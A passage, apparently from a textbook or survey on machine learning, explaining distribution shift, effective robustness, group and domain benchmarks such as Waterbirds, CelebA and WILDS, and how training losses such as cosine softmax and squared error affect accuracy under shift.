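Suppose there are only two standard models, one with 60% accuracy on ordinary images and 50% on shifted ones, and the other with 80% and 70%. In log-odds, these pairs are (0.405, 0) and (1.386, 0.847), so the line through them has slope 0.864 and intercept −0.350. A new model gets 90% on ordinary images, which is 2.197 in log-odds. The line predicts 0.864 × 2.197 − 0.350 = 1.548 on shifted images, or an accuracy of 82.5%. If the model actually gets 84%, its effective robustness is 1.5 points. A line through the unconverted accuracies would have predicted 80%, making the effective robustness 4 points. It would also predict only 90% on shifted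 images for a model with 100% on ordinary ones, whereas the log-odds line's prediction approaches 100% as ordinary accuracy does.

A model's effective robustness can rise even as its accuracy falls on both ordinary and shifted images. Suppose someone retrains the 80% model with a new loss, and it then gets 74% on ordinary images and 66% on shifted ones. The line predicts 63.5% on shifted images for this model, so its effective robustness is 2.5 points. But the original model got 70% on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues call the difference in shifted accuracy relative robustness, τ = acc₂(new model) − acc₂(original model), which here is −4 points. A useful change should make both effective and relative robustness positive.

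### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and fitted the baselines, which predict accuracy on a shifted set from ordinary accuracy, to 78 standard models. The baseline explained practically all the variation between these models on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Newer architectures did better on the shifted sets by about as much as their ordinary accuracy predicted.

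Many of the other models were trained with techniques intended to make them more robust. Some were trained on distorted images. Others used adversarial training, which changes the objective to minimising the loss after an attacker has slightly altered each image to make the loss as high as possible. The table gives some of the results.

| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, in points |
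|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.36 |
| ResNet-50, trained on four corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix (varied distortions) | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.4% | 0.53 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.23 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 85.4% | 65.5% | 1.26 |

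Training on distortions raised accuracy on corrupted images by up to 16 points but had almost no effect on performance on ImageNet-V2. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with average accuracy under corruption and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. Some individual corruptions were better predictors. Effective robustness to one version of the brightness corruption had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. However, a network trained on images with altered brightness still had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNet-V2, so brightness training evidently did not cause the correlation.

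The largest gains on new photographs came from more training data, but they were small. EfficientNet-L2, which was trained partly on 300 million Google images, reached 88.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The line predicted that its accuracy would drop by 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, and it dropped by 7.5. More data did not always help, as the ResNet-101 in the table shows. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. This suggests that the number of images matters less than what the extra images contain.

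Results were different on the renditions in ImageNet-R. A network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained network reached 22.7. The latter also had a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so changing the objective did improve accuracy on these images. Adversarial training also made networks' answers more consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But relative robustness on that dataset averaged −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models, because adversarial training had reduced their ordinary accuracy so much.

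### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) looked for the same pattern in other datasets, with more than 3,000 trained models. It used the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹, instead of log-odds, which makes little practical difference. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version. For satellite images from later years, a line explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy in the region of the world where it was lowest. Neural networks fell on the same line as much older methods, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. Training for longer, using more of the same data or changing the regularisation moved models along the line but not off it.

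A simple model can produce such a line. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and the input is yμ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖)). The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Putting the new values into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (β/(γσ)) θ·Δ/‖θ‖

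In d dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, leaving a line with slope α/γ. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy gets about 82% after the shift, and one with 95% gets about 88%.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 dimensions. Logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, and ridge regression, which minimises squared error with weight decay, fell on the same line relating accuracy before and after the shift. In this setting, a different loss can improve accuracy after the shift only by also improving accuracy before it.

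This result assumes that the shift is unrelated to the features the classifier uses, which is false when a shortcut stops working. In the earlier example with the 90% shortcut, the predictor with the higher ordinary accuracy was the one that failed after the shift.

### Where the line breaks

The line can also fit poorly when there is no shortcut. It explained only 44% of the variation for CIFAR-10 images with independent noise added to every pixel, but 93% when Miller and colleagues added noise with the same covariance as the images. Independent noise does the most harm to features that normally vary little, because it overwhelms them.

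The training objective can matter a lot in this case. Suppose one feature has mean y and variance 1, another has mean 0.2y and variance 0.01, and the two are independent given the label. Least squares without weight decay gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 20, because the second feature has much lower variance. The classifier's accuracy is 98.7%, but it falls to 60% if the shift adds independent noise of variance 1 to both features. Very strong weight decay changes the ratio of the weights to 1 to 0.2, which lowers accuracy before the shift to 85% but raises accuracy after it to 77%. Miller and colleagues likewise found that ridge regression improved robustness in this kind of setting.

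Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, showed no clear linear relation between accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy on a new one. Networks with about 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each network over ten training runs, though strong data augmentation reduced it. On a set of wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, and the relation also depended on the strength of weight decay.

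Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can even reverse the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. They trained networks to tell handwritten digits below five from the rest, with colour as a shortcut, and gave some training images the wrong label. All the networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher ordinary accuracy did better when colour became less informative if few training labels were wrong, but worse if many were.

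The same thing happened with more than 400 networks trained on satellite images, which could use the region of the world as a shortcut. Among networks that fitted noisy labels perfectly, accuracy on ordinary images was negatively correlated with accuracy on shifted ones. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and weaker but still positive when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower network left some noisy labels unfitted.

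To fit a wrong label, a network has to use some detail that sets the example apart from others. Such details may hardly affect predictions on ordinary test data, but a shift that changes many of them can overturn correct predictions. Sanyal and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers with two classes. If the shift tends to push scores from one class towards the other and the original margins are small enough, the probability that it overturns a correct prediction of the first class approaches 100% as the classifier uses more irrelevant features. In their linear experiments, more data raised ordinary accuracy, but it also brought more wrong labels to fit, and accuracy after the shift fell.

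Sanyal and colleagues conjecture that minimising cross-entropy on noisy labels contributes to the problem even before the model fits those labels perfectly. Their results suggest that how closely a model fits its training labels can matter as much as which loss it is trained with, although they did not compare cross-entropy with other losses.

### Benchmarks that may not test for shortcuts

Models with higher ordinary accuracy so often have higher shifted accuracy too, which is surprising if shortcuts are common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the test sets are responsible for this pattern, called accuracy on the line. If a correlation in the training data is still useful in the test data, a model that exploits it does well on both, and its score can't show how it would do if the correlation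 failed. They derive conditions under which a shift does expose reliance on a shortcut, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the pattern.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a diagnosed collapse. A network that relies on the tube would do well in any hospital where most X-rays come from treated patients, but it would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

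Plain ERM often gets the highest shifted accuracy on these benchmarks, but this doesn't show that objectives designed to suppress shortcuts are useless. If every correlation in the training data also helps on a benchmark, ignoring some of them can only lower accuracy. The near-perfect linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 suggests that this may be true of ImageNet-V2 too. That test set was meant to reproduce the original conditions, so there was no reason to remove any particular shortcut.

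A benchmark can also contain harmful shifts that do not show up in its average. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions, such as disease of the lining of the lungs.

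A search like this might find negative correlations by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images using one group of models and measured the correlation in another. The correlation was strongly positive for random selections of images and weakly positive for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative correlations. The size of the effect varied between datasets. In PACS, which tests on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, only about 6% of the images had a clearly negative correlation. A hospital whose patients resemble the full mix would still do best, on average, with the model that has the highest ordinary accuracy, but particular patients would be harmed.

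Robustness on one shifted test set also does not guarantee robustness on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) measured how language models' results on different shifted test sets correlated over the course of fine-tuning, after removing the effect of ordinary accuracy. The remaining correlation was strongly positive for some pairs of test sets and negative for others. The same pair could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

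### Mild and strong versions of the same shift

Test results can depend on how strong a shift is, even when the kind of shift stays the same. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to handwritten digits at ten evenly spaced levels. They trained networks on clean images and the mildest noise, using ERM and more than 20 other methods. For each method, they tested the three networks that did best at level 4 on slightly higher levels.

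The table shows three methods. Spectral decoupling adds a loss term that penalises large logits. VREx penalises differences in loss between the training sets, which here are the clean and the slightly noisy images.

| Network and method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, spectral decoupling | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% |
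| Small network, VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| ResNet-50, ERM | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

With ResNet-50, ERM and spectral decoupling look equally good at level 4 but are 22 points apart at level 6, so a benchmark with only level 4 would not have shown the difference. Each average comes from only three networks, and ERM's accuracy at level 6 has a spread of about 15 points, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. VREx is the best of the three methods with the small network and by far the worst with ResNet-50, so the effect of an objective can also depend on the architecture.

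Li and colleagues found that training on a strong shift sometimes made networks robust to every milder version of that shift. In other tasks, it helped little or even reduced accuracy under mild shifts.

Accuracy can also decline more gradually. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator to produce realistic pictures at controlled distances from the training distribution. For many networks, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the distance, even when people could hardly see a change in the images. Randomly distorting the training images slowed the decline but still left a drop of around 10%. Doubling the number of training images from the same distribution made almost no difference.

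## Benchmarks built from separate domains and groups

A model gets a single accuracy on each ImageNet test set. Other benchmarks give every example a second label for its source or group, such as the hospital that supplied a tissue slide or the background behind a bird. These labels let researchers hold out entire sources for testing or score a model on each group separately.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

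If a model has accuracy aᵍ on group g, and that group makes up a share αᵍ of the data, the model's average accuracy is Σ αᵍaᵍ. Its worst-group accuracy is the lowest aᵍ. If only the group proportions change, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with either land or water in the background. Each picture is labeled as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background as a shortcut would be right 95% of the time on similar data, but always wrong on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

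Real networks do better than that, but the same weakness is visible. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ERM that reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, lists all four groups for a similar network:

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |
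| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% |

These accuracies average 97.0% when weighted by the sizes of the training groups. The average on the test set is 85.8%, because mismatched backgrounds are much more common there than in the training set. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are therefore comparable only if they use the same weights.

CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, blond or dark, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, which is worse than guessing. Blond men make up less than 1% of the data, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by less than a point.

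*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapted CivilComments, a dataset of about 450,000 comments on online articles. Crowdworkers judged whether each comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of eight identities. A model can use the mention of an identity as a shortcut for predicting toxicity. The comments that mention each identity are split into a toxic group and a non-toxic group, and groups for different identities overlap because a comment can mention several. ERM reached 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% worst-group accuracy.

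The table shows the test comments for each identity. The error rates in the last column come from models that Koh and colleagues trained to keep the loss low on both toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Non-toxic comments flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 32% | 27.8% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28% | 26.6% |
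| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27% | 24.0% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23% | 19.3% |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15% | 11.6% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 15% | 12.6% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 14% | 10.0% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9% | 7.4% |

The more often comments about an identity are toxic, the more often the models flag harmless ones, as one would expect if a model uses the mention itself as evidence of toxicity. But comments about some identities may also be harder to judge, and Koh and colleagues point out that human raters may disagree more about them. They had too few examples to test this by training a separate model for each group.

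### New hospitals and new cameras

WILDS contains ten datasets, and Koh and colleagues distinguish two settings. For subpopulation shift, as in CivilComments, the usual measure is performance on the worst group. In domain generalisation, the test data come from domains absent from training, and the usual measure is average performance on those domains.

Camelyon17, which gave such variable results at a new hospital, is a domain generalisation dataset of small image patches from lymph-node slides. Three Dutch hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its slides looked the most different. Earlier research on similar slides suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

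Over ten training runs, a standard network averaged 93.2% on patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. The first figure is inflated because those patches came from the same slides as the training patches. The last would probably have been higher with a different test hospital, so the 23-point gap is not an estimate for hospitals in general.

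iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras. The training photographs come from 243 of the cameras and the test photographs from 48 others, which differ in lighting, vegetation and the animals that pass by. The main measure is macro F1. A species' F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the animals of that species and seldom mistakes others for it, and the macro average gives rare species as much weight as common ones. Macro F1 fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones. Average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photographs contain no animal at all, so average accuracy says little about rare species.

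Later models have done much better. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, an online list of published results with entries up to July 2024, has a top score of 95.4%. ERM reached 92.1% on Camelyon17 with targeted augmentation, which alters the training images in ways chosen for the task. WILDS has since added unlabelled data to eight datasets, but it didn't change the labelled data or the measures, so new results are comparable with the first ones.

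Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* lists a top macro F1 of 46 on new cameras, from December 2022, though such lists can miss newer results. ERM with a large vision transformer reached 41.4. The top score nearly equals the original network's score on familiar cameras, but the newer networks would presumably do better on familiar cameras too, so a gap between familiar and new cameras may remain.

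### When the test data are simply harder

A model may do worse on new data because the new data are harder, in which case training on them would not fully close the gap. This effect can be large in GlobalWheat, another WILDS dataset, where the task is to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields. A model trained on European photographs was 77.1% accurate on European fields and 51.2% accurate on fields in other continents, an apparent loss of 26 points.

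Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the European training images with half of the test images, and tested on the other half. Accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the model trained only on European images. The shift therefore accounted for about 14 points, roughly half of the apparent drop in accuracy. In some regions farmers plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart regardless of where the model was trained.

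A similar check on Camelyon17 gave the opposite result. Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The slides were therefore not too hard to classify, although accuracy still varied a lot between training runs.

Koh and colleagues examined tabular data on pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The task was to predict whether the person had one. Performance differed greatly between racial groups and locations, and was lowest for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training separate models for the worst groups did not reduce the differences. Koh and colleagues concluded that the data were noisier for those groups, possibly because of biased policing, and left the dataset out of WILDS. A different training loss is unlikely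 to help if the records lack the information needed to predict the label.

In their survey, Koh and colleagues found few good public tabular datasets for such tests. COMPAS, a widely used dataset on reoffending, has only a few thousand rows, and logistic regression does about as well on it as a commercial system. Tabular datasets often lack important variables, so the relation between inputs and label can differ between regions. Testing on a held-out region therefore shows both how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs and whether the relation learned from the other regions still holds.

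### Changes over time and in text

FMoW, a set of satellite images in WILDS, combines a change over time with differences between regions. Models learn to recognize 62 kinds of building and land use from images taken before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 or later.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Africa | Worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 59.7% | 69.1% | 58.3% |
| 2016 or later | 53.0% | 32.3% | 32.3% |

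Africa was one of the two easiest regions in the older images and by far the hardest in the newer ones. Comparing regions only in the older images would have missed this, and so would measuring only average accuracy over time. When Koh and colleagues mixed newer images into a training set of the same size, accuracy in the worst region rose to 48.6%, so harder images don't explain most of the failure. They suggest that Africa's different mix of buildings, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes, contributed. But the overall mix changed much less over time, so this alone doesn't explain why the problem appeared only in the newer images.

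Some shifts in text also hurt performance more than others. Koh and colleagues found that performance fell only modestly when they tested models on later Amazon reviews or on other product categories. Differences between reviewers mattered more. A model that predicted star ratings was right 71.9% of the time on average, but only 53.8% of the time for the reviewer at the tenth percentile of accuracy.

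A shortcut can also be a single word. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" often appear in contradictions. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word and have a second sentence that follows from the first. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model had 82.5% average accuracy and 65.7% worst-group accuracy.

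Online language changes quickly, but CivilComments is poorly suited to measuring this because most of its comments come from a period of about a year. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) therefore uses CivilComments for shifts between groups and the HuffPost dataset for change over time.

### Scoring quality and stability separately

If a dataset has no useful domain labels, researchers can compute some. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, did this for trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts how road users will move. They took about 45,000 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and divided them in three ways. Each time they held back about 15% of the scenes for testing:

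- scenes with the most background road users, meaning those that do not affect the self-driving car (the test versions leave these road users out);
- scenes with the highest scores for safety risk to the car;
- scenes with unusual road layouts, mostly long, straight roads.

Each model gets two scores. Quality compares its errors with those of a naive model that knows only the car's own past movement. Stability compares its errors with those of the same model when the split is random. For an error measure m, the ratio is

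ρ = m(reference)/m(model)

A ratio above 1 means that the model has a smaller error than the reference. Navarro and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ratios for familiar and held-back scenes, √(ρ_seen ρ_unseen), then average over five error measures. Averaging again over the three splits gives these scores:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
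| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable and by far the least accurate. As with effective robustness, a good stability score alone is no reason to prefer a model. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so a small gap, such as 2.28 versus 2.24, may not reflect a real difference.

The stability score can hide higher error on risky scenes. In the safety split, Wayformer's final-position error was 2.11 metres on familiar scenes and 2.36 metres on risky ones, an increase of 11%. With a random split, the errors were 2.31 and 2.33 metres. The stability score for this measure is therefore √(2.306/2.113 × 2.327/2.356), or 1.04, which counts as an improvement. Removing the riskiest scenes made the familiar ones easier, and this gain outweighed the higher error on the risky ones.

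### Artificial pictures and small groups

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds pictures by combining birds from one photograph collection with backgrounds from another, and they chose how often the two would match. Researchers can therefore study one shortcut in isolation and vary its strength, but a method that works on such pictures may not work elsewhere. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. However, ERM also fails on the rare group in CelebA, whose photographs are real, so its failure on Waterbirds is not just a product of artificial images.

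Worst-group accuracy is also less certain than average accuracy because it is measured on fewer examples. The smallest test group in CivilComments has 520 comments, so at an accuracy of 56%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 2 points. ERM's worst-group accuracy also had a standard deviation of 3.6 points between training runs. With both sources of variation, an apparent gain of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

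WILDS also has a selection effect, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which standard models did much worse after the shift. The benchmark is useful for testing remedies, but it cannot show how often shifts do serious harm in practice.

### Group labels in the validation data

Researchers use a validation set to choose settings such as the strength of weight decay and when to stop training. If the validation set has group labels, they can pick the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. This can make a large difference to worst-group accuracy on the test data, even if the training objective ignores groups. The table shows Sagawa and colleagues' ERM results on the test data with three settings.

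| Setting | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Few passes over the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy varies by less than 4 points across settings, while worst-group accuracy varies by 53 points. On CelebA, the setting with the best average accuracy does not have the best worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues searched a wider range of settings and selected by worst-group validation accuracy, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. A fair comparison of two losses therefore requires the same search and validation labels for both.

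Many methods are presented as needing no group labels for training but still use them for validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji et al., 2026) lists four such methods, with worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds between 86.7% and 92.1%. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst training group and uses group labels for both training and validation, reached 90.7%. The best of the four, deep feature reweighting, retrains a network's last layer on validation data with equal numbers from each group, so it does use group labels for training.

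A reasonable defence of these methods is that labelling a small validation set takes much less work than labelling all the training data. Kumar tried to do without group labels altogether. He blurred each training image and noted whether the trained network's prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the birds on mismatched backgrounds and at most 7.3% of the images in each of the other groups. Retraining with more weight on the images whose predictions changed raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. This was one training run on one dataset, and he did not test other amounts of blur.

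In domain generalisation, the corresponding choice is whether to validate on familiar or new domains. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues got 70.3% accuracy at the test hospital when they validated on a separate new hospital, and 65.8% when they validated on the training hospitals. The difference was 1.2 points of macro F1 on iWildCam and zero on Amazon reviews. Validating on familiar domains worked better on DomainBed, another collection of domain generalisation datasets. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because DomainBed has fewer domains, which differ more from each other.

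### Domains that pretraining may have covered

A held-back camera or country, like the renditions in ImageNet-R, may not be new to a network that first trained on web images. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), for example, starts from CLIP networks, which OpenAI trained on captioned web images. It fine-tunes them on iWildCam and FMoW, then tests them on held-back locations.

Koh and colleagues addressed part of this problem from the start. Camelyon17 has one ranking for networks trained from scratch and another that allows pretraining and methods designed for stained slides. On iWildCam, they mark entries that use MegaDetector, an animal detector whose training images are not public. But their own iWildCam baseline started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so even the first results depended on data from outside the benchmark.

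An ecologist identifying animals may not care whether a model's ability comes from pretraining or from the benchmark's training data, if the model also works on new cameras. Researchers measuring the effect of a loss need to start from the same pretrained network each time. Any overlap between the pretraining data and the test domains is then the same for every loss they compare, although it may leave less room for the losses to differ.

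## Replacing cross-entropy with another standard loss

The most direct way to test whether the loss matters is to train the same network on the same data with a different loss. This usually changes accuracy by at most one or two percentage points on test data from the training distribution. On data from other distributions, it can help slightly or do considerable harm, depending mainly on whether the new data contain the same classes as the training data.

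### Squared error as a classification loss

There is little evidence for preferring cross-entropy, though it is the default in most software. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared it with squared error on 28 text, speech and image tasks, averaging five training runs for each. They used networks and settings that other researchers had chosen for cross-entropy. For squared error, they changed only the learning rate and, on tasks with many classes, the scale of the loss. Squared error did at least as well as cross-entropy on 22 tasks.

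Most of the differences between squared error and cross-entropy were small. When the language model BERT judged whether two news sentences meant the same thing, it was right 83.8% of the time after training with squared error and 82.1% with cross-entropy. One speech recogniser got 9.8% of words wrong with squared error and 10.6% with cross-entropy, but it was trained for longer with squared error. With equal training, its squared-error result was 10.3%. Cross-entropy was slightly better on images, mostly because of one network, EfficientNet on ImageNet.

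Models trained with different losses can do equally well on ordinary test data and still disagree on unusual inputs. Suppose the training data are the input (1, 0) with label +1 and the input (−3, −1) with label −1, and the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Squared error is zero only if each score equals its label, which requires the weights (1, −2). The hinge loss is zero whenever each margin (the label times the score) is at least 1. With very slight weight decay, it leads to the smallest weights that achieve this, which are (1, 0) and give margins of 1 and 3. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but for the new input (1, 1) the first gives a score of −1 and the second gives +1.

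Squared error puts weight on the second feature here only because this lowers a margin from 3 to 1. Whether that helps or hurts depends on the true label of (1, 1), which can't be determined from the training data.

The hinge loss and squared error produce the same classifier if the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1 make every margin exactly 1. This is more likely when there are far more features than examples, because the training inputs are then often nearly perpendicular, so fitting one example hardly changes the margins of the others. Hui and Belkin cite a proof by Muthukumar and colleagues that the two classifiers are the same in some such settings.

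### Nine objectives on ImageNet

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine objectives. They tuned each objective's settings and training time on held-out ImageNet images, so they did not choose them for robustness.

The nine objectives include plain cross-entropy, label smoothing and squared error on the logits. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question and adds up the logistic losses. Three more objectives keep cross-entropy but regularize the last layer. One increases the weight decay on that layer, another adds a penalty β‖z‖² on the logits z, and the third uses dropout, which randomly zeroes some of the layer's inputs during training.

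The last two objectives use normalisation. Logit normalisation divides the logits by their overall length before converting them into probabilities:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/(τ‖z‖)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/(τ‖z‖))

Cosine softmax instead computes the score of class k from an angle:

zₖ = cos(wₖ, x)/τ + bₖ

Here x is the feature vector that enters the last layer, wₖ is that layer's weight vector for class k, and bₖ is a constant. The temperature τ, typically about 0.05, controls how confident the predictions can become.

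With plain cross-entropy, a network can reduce its loss on an image it already classifies correctly by making the feature vector longer. Suppose the features are (3, 4), the weights are (1, 0) for the wrong class and (0, 1) for the right one, and the constants are zero. The scores are 3 and 4, so the right class gets a probability of 0.73. Doubling the features raises this to 0.88. With cosine softmax and τ = 0.05, the scores are 12 and 16 and the probability is 0.98, however long the feature vector is. To reduce the loss further, training has to decrease the angle between the features and the right class's weights, or increase the angle between the features and the wrong class's weights.

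The table gives the average accuracy for each objective on ordinary ImageNet and on the shifted test sets. The last column is the mean corruption error, where lower is better.

| Training objective | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | Sketch | ImageNet-R | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 65.0% | 2.7% | 21.8% | 36.8% | 75.9 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 65.7% | 3.8% | 22.5% | 37.8% | 75.2 |
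| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 65.9% | 3.3% | 22.6% | 36.6% | 74.6 |
| More last-layer weight decay | 77.7% | 65.8% | 3.3% | 23.1% | 37.7% | 74.1 |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 65.4% | 3.1% | 23.0% | 37.2% | 74.5 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% | 22.8% | 38.1% | 74.3 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8% | 65.8% | 4.8% | 23.7% | 39.2% | 73.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 65.8% | 4.6% | 24.8% | 38.7% | 72.5 |
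| Squared error | 77.2% | 65.3% | 4.5% | 22.4% | 36.3% | 74.6 |

On ImageNet-V2, every objective's gain over cross-entropy is within 0.1 points of its gain on ImageNet, so none of these losses has any noticeable effective robustness to newly collected photographs.

Sketches and renditions give a different result. Sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax have the same ImageNet accuracy, so predictions based on that accuracy would be the same for both. But cosine softmax is 2.2 points better on sketches and 2.1 points better on renditions, where sigmoid cross-entropy is slightly worse than plain cross-entropy. The reported uncertainty of these averages is about 0.1 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

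Cosine softmax reduces the error score on corrupted images by 3.4. Since AlexNet gets about 78% of these images wrong, this equals roughly 2.7 points of accuracy. If accuracy rises as much on corrupted images as on clean ones, as it did between AlexNet and ResNet-50, about 0.9 of the 2.7 points come from better accuracy on clean images. Sigmoid cross-entropy raises accuracy on corrupted images by about 1 point, which is close to the gain expected from its accuracy on clean images.

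The gains on ImageNet-A are harder to interpret, because a network that makes different errors from the ResNet-50 used to select the photographs will do better on them even if it is no more robust. Squared error raises accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.7% to 4.5% and hardly changes ordinary accuracy, but Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with squared error made predictions unlike those of networks trained with any of the other losses.

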